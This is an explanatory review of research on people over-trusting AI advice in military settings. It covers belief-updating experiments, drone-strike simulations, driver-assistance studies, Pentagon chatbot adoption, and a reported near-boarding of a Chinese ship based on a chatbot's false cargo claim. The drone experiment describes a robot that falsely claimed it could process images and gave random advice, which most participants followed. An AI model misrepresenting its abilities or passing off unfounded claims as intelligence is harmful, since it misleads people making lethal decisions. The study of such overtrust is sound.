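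Participants were also slow to change their minds once they saw how the AI performed. To measure this, the researchers needed to know how firmly each person held the starting belief. They asked how it would change if the AI's next answer were right, and how it would change if the answer were wrong. From the replies they worked out n₀, the number of imagined earlier answers that would make a belief that firm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives the correct change after each answer:

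change = (result − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and t is the number of answers seen so far. Suppose a user thinks the AI is 80% accurate, as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, and its first answer is wrong. Her estimate should change by (0 − 0.8) / (10 + 1), or about −0.07, and fall to 73%. Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the formula requires, so a user who did the same would end up at about 76%.

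Slow updating also delays trust that an AI has earned, so it isn't a bias towards machines. It does harm when the starting belief is too high. If the AI gives this user three right answers out of ten, her estimate of its accuracy should fall to 55% under Bayes' rule. If she moved only half as far each time, her estimate would still be about 68%. She also saw the correct answer after every round, whereas a commander choosing between plans does not.

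Beliefs also affected behaviour, with a belief 10 points higher multiplying the odds of letting the AI answer by about 1.2. The carry-over between tasks makes it possible to estimate roughly how much this affects reliance. If two people ended one task with beliefs 40 points apart, and the less trusting one let the AI answer half the time at the start of the next, the other would do so about 55% to 58% of the time. This difference is modest, but it could matter across thousands of decisions.

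People who were confident in their own ability let the AI answer fewer questions than less confident people who believed in it just as much, which suggests that experienced commanders may be less affected. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy were no more cautious, and they started with slightly higher expectations of the AI.

These participants used one assistant throughout, but an officer's email assistant and targeting software may come from different companies. There is some evidence that people also carry beliefs about one system over to another. Biswas and colleagues cite an experiment by Richardson and others in which an algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms. In their work on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system tended to extend their trust in it to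 other systems, which may have been less capable.

### Trust that varies with the task

In another experiment, people did distinguish between an AI's tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech five tasks to do with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files and send messages on a user's computer. The students used it to find a payment deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a two-day schedule and check which version of an assignment to submit.

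On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 for four of the jobs but only 3.10 for the email. The students rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at an average of 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other job. All 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as a risk, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

This is limited evidence against the idea that people hold a single belief about AI. The students also thought the agent had been less successful with the email (3.70) than with the other jobs (4.30 to 4.80), so some of the drop in trust may reflect its performance. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that their result can be reconciled with the carry-over experiment if people carry over a general view of an AI's competence but decide task by task how much freedom to give it.

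If so, these students' caution may not help a commander much. They trusted the agent most when it recommended an internship, which they were free to accept or reject. They trusted it about as much to check an assignment, although the researchers had designed that task to have the highest stakes. A military decision-support system also only makes recommendations, so officers may feel at ease with one that tells them where to fire, even if they are wary of software that can fire a weapon itself.

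### Familiarity with AI

The nine-country study by Horowitz and Kahn relates people's background in AI to their reliance on it in a military task, identifying aircraft. The researchers gave each of about 9,000 adults a background score. Familiarity, such as having read or heard about AI, made up two fifths of the score. Experience, meaning programming or using applications that the person recognised as AI, made up another two fifths. The rest came from a two-question quiz that only 25 people answered fully correctly.

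Reliance on the AI's advice first rose with background and then fell. The researchers estimated how often people would switch to the AI's answer at each level, holding other characteristics constant:

| Measure | Switch rate at the lowest level | Highest switch rate | Switch rate at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
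| Overall background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People with no background in AI are wary of it, those with a little think they understand it, and those with a lot know when to question it. Switching peaked near the average background score, so the most reliant people were typical members of the public.

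Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little background in AI over-relied on it, but the switch rate alone can't establish this. It includes switches to both right and wrong answers, and the advice was right or wrong at random, so people who switched more often accepted more corrections as well as more errors. How well people chose when to switch is better evidence. Among those who had done worst during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background increased. People who knew AI well seem to have been more selective as well as less reliant on it.

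The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone became more or less reliant on AI by using it. It also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. An officer who now works with one every day has a lot of experience but may know little about how it fails. Horowitz and Kahn's score adds experience and knowledge together, so their curve doesn't predict how such an officer would behave.

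Two earlier surveys suggest that familiarity with AI has less influence on support for autonomous weapons than on support for other uses. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) analysed representative samples of 1,000 American adults each from 2018 and 2020. The surveys measured support for autonomous vehicles, surgery, cyber defence and weapons. In 2020, high familiarity with AI, compared with low familiarity, went with 9% more support for autonomous vehicles, 10% more for surgery and 6% more for cyber defence. Familiarity had no significant relationship with support for weapons, which was also the lowest of the four, at 2.03 on a scale from 1 to 4.

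So people don't automatically extend a good opinion of AI to every use. However, Horowitz and colleagues also tested each question in their familiarity measure separately, and the one closest to everyday use asked whether people used AI at home or at work. Those who said they did were more likely to support autonomous weapons, as well as autonomous vehicles and surgery.

The surveys measured opinions about whether society should use autonomous systems, not how much people rely on AI advice. A person can oppose autonomous weapons and still accept an AI's assessment of where the enemy is. The estimates for high familiarity also rest on few people, because only 46 of the 1,000 respondents in 2020 scored 4 or 5 on the five-point familiarity measure.

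*Adopting AI* also tested whether people more readily accept a machine for work they already leave to someone else. Of those who had never used a ride-hailing app, 42% supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60% of those who had. Commanders leave most analysis to their staffs, so they might also be willing to leave it to software. But the idea did not hold for surgery. Almost everyone leaves operations to a surgeon, yet respondents supported autonomous surgery no more than autonomous vehicles.

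### How drivers' attention changes

Driver assistance shows what can happen when people supervise a machine that nearly always works. *Partial automation* steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has studied how drivers behave as they get used to it.

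In a study described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, volunteers drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning. Once used to the system, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

A later study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 29 Volvo drivers for a month. They were distracted for 30% of the time they used the partial automation system, according to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024). IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that some drivers multitasked more as they grew comfortable with the system, while others were more distracted with it from the start.

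A companion study looked at Tesla's Autopilot, which warns drivers who seem inattentive. Its 14 participants drove more than 12,000 miles with the system and set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. Many learned the timing of the warnings well enough to prevent stronger interventions, and some nudged the wheel just to carry on with whatever was distracting them. An officer who has to click "approve" on each of a hundred detections could similarly learn to click without checking them.

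Expertise doesn't necessarily prevent over-trust. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested Autopilot in a Model X and praised it in an email, which Kahn and colleagues quote. "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits," he wrote, because he was absorbed in emails and calls, though he knew this was not a recommended use. McNeill had every opportunity to learn the system's limits, but a few smooth drives were enough to make him rely on it too much.

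His lapse made him miss some exits, but other drivers' lapses have had worse consequences. The US road safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles to add stronger alerts. These figures don't establish that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because they include no comparison with similar journeys without it.

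The driving studies are small and cover only attention to one system on one task. They support the idea that good performance weakens checking, but they do not show whether people who become less watchful in a car also become less watchful in command. The tasks also differ, because a driver has to stay alert for hours in case something happens, while a commander considers a recommendation at a particular moment and can decide to examine it closely.

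### Chatbots in military offices

The US armed forces have quickly adopted chatbots for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models, including Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, ChatGPT and Grok. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes figures from James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform, and about 500,000 seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. In early 2025, about 80,000 people in the department had used such tools at all.

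The exact number of users is uncertain. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more users in that week than Mazol reported for the platform's whole existence. Either the officials counted differently or one of them was wrong. By either count, more than half of the department's personnel have used the platform.

Pentagon personnel use AI for more than emails. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials' enthusiasm for having it write reports to lawmakers. According to Harper, personnel had also used the platform to create 100,000 agents to help with their jobs by April 2026.

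None of these figures separates commanders from clerks or measures how often users check what the AI writes and find mistakes. Frequent use does not necessarily mean trust, because a careful officer might use a chatbot every day and verify every sentence.

Office work and operations are also becoming less separate. Mazol said the department would put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks. An officer could use the same chatbot to draft a leave request and summarise intelligence about an enemy brigade. This would closely resemble the carry-over experiment, in which one assistant did several unrelated tasks with very different accuracy. But the officer, unlike the participants, would not see the right answer after each attempt.

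In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, civilian knowledge workers reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. This fits the argument about everyday use, but people are not always good judges of how hard they think. The survey also can't show whether confidence in the AI makes people check less, or whether people who prefer not to check persuade themselves that the AI is reliable. Spending less effort is also often the right choice for routine tasks such as writing an email.

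None of these researchers followed people from everyday use of AI to a command decision. Biswas and colleagues traced beliefs from one civilian task to another, Horowitz and Kahn related general background to a simple military task, and the driving researchers watched habits form within a single system. A direct test would randomly assign officers to do several months of the same daily work with or without a chatbot. Both groups would then receive a seriously flawed AI plan for an operation, and the researchers would count how many officers in each group found the flaw. It is reasonable to expect everyday use to affect commanders, but without such a test nobody can say by how much.

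### Losing the skill to check

Officers who rely on AI may lose the ability to check its work, even when they want to. People learn to judge plans and assessments largely by producing them. A staff officer who writes an intelligence estimate from the original reports finds out which reports contradict each other and how much of the conclusion is guesswork. If an AI writes the draft, the officer can finish more estimates but gets less practice writing them. Rebuilding a lost skill takes longer than correcting a habit of careless checking, which an order can end within a day. The loss can also go unnoticed, because an officer who can't recognise a weak estimate has no reason to think anything is wrong.

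Canter (2026) has worked as a staff officer in the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence community. In *Automating the Action Officer*, he favours automation and believes that AI could do much of a staff officer's work, but warns that too much automation would "atrophy the critical thinking skills" of the workforce. He divides staff work into five stages: receiving a requirement, assigning it, analysing the problem, producing a paper or briefing, and following up. The danger presumably depends on which stages AI takes over. Officers lose little by letting software assign and track tasks, but analysis is where they practise framing a problem and breaking it into parts. The plans officer who used AI only as a coach kept this practice.

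Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders who routinely defer to an AI give up the practice that helps them develop *coup d'œil*. The Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz used this term for the ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation, which he thought depended partly on talent but also on education, experience and repeated practice. If Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are right, the damage could get worse over time, because a commander with weaker judgement has more reason to defer again.

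Their claim that people accept automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when these are demonstrably wrong, is less convincing. The cadets and young civilians in the aircraft task followed an AI's wrong advice far less often. The rate evidently varies widely with the task and the people, so no single range can describe commanders in general.

There is also a case for letting some skills go. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that armed forces have handed mental work to machines for generations, from the bombsights of the Second World War to satellite-guided bombs. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from American aircraft carriers. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they could, and correcting it by hand makes a crash more likely, so insisting that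 pilots practise and use the manual skill would lead to deaths.

However, the navy can observe whether each launch succeeds, so its trust in the computer is based on the computer's record at that task. The flight manual also instructs pilots to monitor the launch closely, so they still need to recognise when it is going wrong. An AI that recommends battle plans has no comparable record, and a commander needs much the same skill to recognise a bad plan as to make a good one.

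Canter, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat give reasons to expect officers to lose skill, but they don't measure any loss. Testing today's commanders would not settle the question, because they learned to plan before chatbots existed. The junior officers who now draft their papers with GenAI.mil will take about 20 years to reach senior command, and any loss of judgement may not be visible until then.

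## How time pressure, uncertainty and fear of blame favour the machine's answer

Even people who have kept their skills can follow wrong advice they could check. In a 1992 simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others, pilots got advice from an automated checklist to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Only a quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist made the same mistake. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes this experiment and sets out two rival explanations of such errors.

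### Saving effort or believing the machine

According to the *effort explanation*, people use the machine's answer as a shortcut because finding and weighing other information takes work. This fits a pilot who never looks at the engine gauges. According to the *belief explanation*, people overestimate the machine's abilities and may follow it even after seeing evidence against it. This fits a pilot who sees that the gauges contradict the checklist but trusts the checklist anyway.

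Researchers can tell the two apart by recording whether people look at the other evidence, or by changing the conditions:

| Change in conditions | Prediction if people are saving effort | Prediction if people believe the machine is better |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence appears beside the machine's answer | Most errors disappear | Errors continue |
| Other evidence becomes harder to reach | Errors increase | Errors change little |
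| People learn that the machine is less accurate than they thought | Errors change little | Errors decrease |

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka tested both explanations on students. In one experiment, 80 students did a simplified flying task with 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. Skitka told these students that the aid made mistakes and the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

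These students underrated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. They most likely made errors because they didn't look at the gauges. But students who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate also made more errors, so this belief may have contributed. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

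Skitka then tested what people do when they don't have to look for conflicting information. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges pointed to a fault in the other. They made 18 choices, and each time Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally chose whichever source was more reliable. Two similar experiments, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also found no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to look for conflicting information, not because they see it and then discount it.

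This is good evidence against a general preference for machines, but it doesn't rule out the belief explanation. The students knew how reliable the computer was, so they couldn't overestimate it. A commander weighing an AI's plan has to guess how reliable the AI is.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite two experiments in which people followed an AI against their own judgement. In a study by Rosbach and others, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 cases, they replaced their own estimate with the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. The experts had already examined the evidence, so a failure to look can't explain the 38 harmful changes. But some may have been unsure of their estimates, in which case deferring would have been reasonable.

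In the other experiment, by Klingbeil and others, players in a game saw a stranger's record and then decided whether to cooperate with that person. Among players who thought the stranger was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when encouraged to by advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect.

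Each explanation is probably right for some errors. An analyst who accepts a hundred detections without opening the images is saving effort. A commander who hears the staff's objections to an AI's plan and adopts it anyway probably trusts the AI. Showing them more evidence may not help.

Some of what looks like deference to the machine may also be a preference for action. In Skitka's nuclear scenario, students tended to follow whichever source, computer or gauges, recommended shutting down the reactor. The tendency was much stronger when doing nothing could endanger people's health. Targeting software mostly recommends action, so a commander who fears the consequences of waiting might approve its proposals without trusting it much.

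### The drone-strike experiments

Sometimes people have no way to check the machine's answer and must choose between it and their own uncertain judgement. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) created this situation in two experiments with simulated drone strikes, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*.

Participants saw eight aerial photographs in about five seconds. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence, received a robot's opinion, and could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they were right.

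To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. The robot told participants it could process such images but might make mistakes. In fact, it could not process them, and it disagreed with participants in half the rounds whether or not they were right.

The first experiment tested 135 students, with a life-sized robot either in the room or projected on a screen. The second tested 423 American adults online, with one of three on-screen robots.

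| Result | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), reports this as a fall in accuracy from about 70% to about 50%. But that fall applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed. Over all 12 rounds, the students' accuracy fell less, by about nine percentage points to roughly 63%, because they almost always kept their answers when the robot agreed.

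### Why random advice lowers accuracy

Random advice contains no information about the target. When the robot disagreed with a student, its answer was right only if the student's was wrong, which happened about 28% of the time. In every 100 disagreements, the students therefore had about 72 right answers to lose and only 28 wrong ones to correct. The result depends on how often they gave up each kind:

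final accuracy = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Here p is the share of first answers that were right, a is the share of right answers people gave up, and b is the share of wrong answers they corrected. If the students had changed 58.3% of both their right and their wrong answers, they would have lost 42 right answers and gained 16, and their accuracy would have fallen to 46%.

They did better than that because they had some sense of when they were wrong. The published figures imply that they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. To avoid losing accuracy, they would have had to change wrong answers about 2.6 times as readily as right ones. Random advice therefore makes people who are usually right less accurate, unless they are very good at spotting their own mistakes.

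The students' results are safer to rely on than those from the online experiment, whose figures are harder to reconcile. Final accuracy of 41.3% in the online experiment would normally mean that people gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report the reverse.

### What the confidence ratings add

On a scale from 0 to 100, the students' confidence in their first answers averaged 55. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started at 66, and those who switched to the robot's answer had started at 49. After switching, they were still at about 48, so they were no surer of the robot's answer than they had been of their own.

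When the robot agreed with the students, their confidence rose by 16 points, although it agreed at random. A commander who has some doubts about a mistaken view might likewise lose them when an AI gives the same answer, and then not ask for a second opinion. A switch rate would not reveal this harm, because the commander's answer stays the same.

The participants' trust in the robot was unjustified, since the only evidence for its ability was its own introduction. But they had little chance of discovering that it was guessing. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with them in about four rounds out of 12, if its errors were independent of theirs, so six disagreements were only weak evidence of guessing. Given what they believed about the robot, it was reasonable to accept its answer when they felt unsure.

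That belief was common. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. People who rated the robot higher relative to themselves changed their answers more often. This supports the belief explanation, although participants gave the ratings afterwards and may have been justifying their choices. The effort explanation hardly applies, because the symbol had disappeared and there was no instrument to consult.

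The experiments' main limitation is that nobody received advice from a human. People who had barely seen a symbol might have deferred to another person just as often. In *Robots in the moral loop*, robot and human assistants changed almost equal shares of cadets' choices, but the cadets faced a moral dilemma with no right answer. Holbrook and colleagues therefore show that uncertain people readily accept a machine's answer, but not that a machine has more influence than a person.

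The robot's human features explain little of the result. A box-like machine that gave its opinion only as text changed 65.1% of answers, compared with 67.9% for the humanlike robot. This makes the finding more relevant to military software, which usually has no human features. Participants were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, so advice to kill may meet more resistance than advice to hold fire.

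No one seems to have repeated the drone test with soldiers or a human adviser. Holbrook's laboratory has since studied robots in virtual-reality emergencies. In one study, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*, more than half of participants delayed evacuating because a robot told them to stay. That extends the finding to another kind of danger.

### Trainee officers who trusted their eyes

By contrast, AI labels had no detectable effect on the decisions of Australian trainee officers in the shooting experiment by Dobos and colleagues. The researchers wanted to know whether such labels lead to more ethical choices. They counted a decision as correct if it followed the laws of war and the order given to participants to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

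The trainees needed help with some films. In one series, a stranger came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera. If the researchers used the standard logistic model, their estimates imply that trainees watching the sharper footage decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% when it was a camera. Yet the labels did not help significantly, even in blurrier footage.

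The trainees could watch the stranger for up to 20 seconds, while the drone participants had to rely on a fading memory. This difference probably matters more than the warning that labels could be inaccurate, which can't be the full explanation because the drone robot also warned people that it could be wrong, and most followed it anyway. Dobos and colleagues propose that people favour their own eyesight because they have relied on it all their lives.

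If so, people take advice when they feel unsure, whether or not they are likely to be wrong. The trainees may have felt sure of what they saw even in films where most of them made the wrong decision. Commanders usually work from maps and reports, so their situation is closer to that of the drone participants.

### When checking takes longer than the decision allows

Commanders often have too little time to check the available evidence. Suppose a launcher will move in 10 minutes, and tracing the reports behind the AI's identification takes 40. The commander can act on the unchecked recommendation or let the launcher go, because it will have moved before a full check is finished.

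The problem grows with the number of recommendations. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI that finds 50 in a day. If five analysts each spend eight hours a day reviewing targets, and a thorough check takes one analyst an hour, they can check 40 targets a day, 10 fewer than the AI finds.

| Recommendations | Analyst time available for each | Share that can receive a one-hour check |
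|---|---|---|
| 100 a year | 8,760 minutes (146 hours) | All |
| 50 a day | 48 minutes | 80% |
| 200 a day | 12 minutes | 20% |
| 500 a day | 4.8 minutes | 8% |

The staffing and checking times are invented, but hundreds of targets a day is realistic. US forces struck an average of more than 340 a day during the 38 days of strikes on Iran that officials described. Checking 500 recommendations thoroughly would require 63 analysts instead of five, which would remove much of the staff saving that made the system attractive.

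When time is too short to check every recommendation, approval becomes the default if commanders see a missed target as a failure, or if superiors judge a staff by how many targets it processes. A headquarters could instead let every unchecked recommendation lapse, which would protect people on the ground. The analysts could also check only the most dangerous cases, but they would need to know which those are before checking them.

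Experimenters sometimes build a similar shortage into their tasks. In *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference*, participants monitored an AI's reports of troop movements from nine simulated satellites. They could review only two at a time, and the display changed every 30 seconds, so they had to leave some of the reports unchecked.

Explanations may not solve the problem, because people need time to check those too. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational for individuals to rely on automation. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if analysts have no time to verify targets, as reports of approvals within seconds in Gaza suggest, the resulting errors are misuse of the system rather than automation bias, which places responsibility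 on whoever set the pace.

Time pressure may make errors larger without making them more frequent. When Rosbach and others hurried the pathologists, they followed the AI's wrong advice no more often, but their estimates were further from the truth when they did. The study was small and its participants were specialists. They also still had time to form their own view, so the study doesn't show what happens when people have no time to do so.

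A slow staff also limits destruction by limiting how many targets a force can strike. Shereshevsky points out that the law permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and that armed forces leave many alone partly because they lack the capacity to strike them all. If an AI removes that limit, a commander may approve many more strikes even when each recommendation is accurate. Shereshevsky's argument is theoretical and hasn't been drawn from experiments.

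### Blame for following and for overruling

A commander can also follow an AI's advice without believing it, because overruling it carries a greater risk of blame. Suppose the AI warns of an ambush, the commander ignores the warning, and soldiers die. Investigators will find that the warning was correct and that the commander rejected it. If the commander instead follows a false warning and the delay leads to deaths elsewhere, the commander can say that the army had approved the system and that anyone would have done the same.

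A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let q be the chance, in the officer's view, that the AI is right. Let F be the blame for following wrong advice and R the blame for rejecting right advice, and assume that good outcomes bring no blame. An officer who only wants to minimise blame will follow the AI when (1 − q)F is less than qR, which means when

q > F / (F + R)

If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice bring equal blame, the officer follows advice that is more likely right than wrong. If rejecting right advice brings four times as much blame, the officer needs only a 20% chance that the advice is right, and would follow a recommendation that he or she thinks has a 25% chance of being right.

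Some civilian professionals seem to behave this way. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software predicted behaviour reliably, yet preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions. They also describe American doctors who fear being marked as overprescribers, and possibly losing their licences, if they depart from the recommendations of a system called NarxCare. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count such cases as automation bias, because the person does not over-trust the machine. But the reliance may be just as unjustified, and telling these professionals how often the software fails would not help much, since they already doubt it.

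People may also want to protect themselves from guilt. Dobos and colleagues use the term *moral buffering* for when people feel less responsible for a terrible outcome because they acted on a machine's advice. Skitka found that students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who had made many errors may have wanted to shift some of the blame to the aid.

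Having to answer for the result may instead make people check more carefully. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found that people who felt accountable were less prone to the bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat identification task in which mistakes could mean firing on friendly forces. Its 52 undergraduate participants made more identification errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

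Results from professional pilots are weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But they may have been more conscientious, in which case an order making everyone accountable would not produce the same behaviour.

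Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both students had to monitor the instruments, and found no significant difference in errors. Sharing responsibility with a second officer therefore does not necessarily reduce errors.

Whether being answerable makes people check more probably depends on what their superiors want. In a typical experiment, people answer to a researcher who cares about accuracy and has no stake in the machine. A commander may answer to a general who introduced the system and expects the staff to use it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who must justify their decisions may favour the advice they expect others to value. The same motive would push a commander whose general distrusts AI to reject good recommendations.

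Following a machine's advice may also not be the safer excuse in war. A commander who kills civilians on an AI's recommendation may be accused of letting a computer decide. In *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli military personnel were especially averse to the AI's advice when a strike would cause high collateral damage, which is when blame would be heaviest. If they had expected the AI to protect them from blame, they should have preferred its advice in those cases. But their answers could not end their careers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how fear of blame affects commanders.

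## How an AI's error comes to look like a finished intelligence report

Commanders can be wary of an AI's advice only if they know an AI produced it. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report whose central claim came from a chatbot. Officials apparently discovered the chatbot's role only shortly before the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September.

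### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

The error began with information about the ship's cargo manifest, the list of goods on board. The information came from Special Operations Command Pacific, a US headquarters in Hawaii. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a retelling of CNN's story, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command put the information into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly answered that the ship carried components for a nuclear weapons programme.

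The analyst missed the mistake, used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders treated the report as accurate and began preparing to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

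All of this rests on people whom CNN did not name, and some details have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passage in which CNN sets out its sourcing:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of those sources |
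| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, and another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

The remark about a war is one person's judgement. An armed boarding would have risked a clash with China, but nobody can know how China would have responded.

The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. It did not answer CNN's questions, and *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) quotes an official saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, or what the ship was really carrying. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN also did not specify where the ship was going.

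Nobody has published the chatbot's answer either, so two different mistakes are possible. The model may have named goods that were not on the manifest, which anyone could have caught within minutes by comparing the answer with the manifest. Or it may have read the manifest correctly but inferred too much from it. Many pumps, valves and metals have both civilian and nuclear uses, so it would have taken a specialist to catch that mistake.

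*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes the incident as an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That description fits the analyst, who seems to have accepted a wrong answer without checking it, better than it fits the commanders. If the commanders did not know that a chatbot had supplied the central claim, they were trusting a colleague's report, as they had many times before, and a survey of their attitudes to AI would not have predicted what they did.

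CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive. This doesn't establish how common such errors are, and journalists are more likely to hear about errors that officials catch than about ones that nobody notices.

### How the warning signs disappear

A commander can usually judge a human analyst's report by more than its conclusion. The commander may know whether the analyst is careful or tends to exaggerate. Clumsy passages and gaps can show where the analyst struggled, and notes on sources show how much evidence there is. A few questions in person may reveal that the analyst is less sure than the report implies.

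Good writing used to be a weak sign of good work, because both took effort. Suppose 80% of well-founded reports are well written, but only 40% of badly founded ones are. Good writing then doubles the odds that a report is well founded. If an AI drafts every report and they all read well, good writing no longer helps the commander tell well-founded reports from badly founded ones. A commander who still treats it as a sign of good work will trust bad reports more than before.

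People seem to be swayed by how an AI's answer is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people AI answers to test questions, with explanations, and asked how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated the AI's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants were members of the public judging answers to quiz questions, and professional readers of intelligence may be harder to impress. But professionals read quickly and have less reason to be suspicious of a document that looks like all the others.

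The second use of AI on the ship report probably mattered because it put the analysis in the standard format, which, according to Ynet, military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that this apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's answer unchanged, readers would at least have known that it came from a chatbot.

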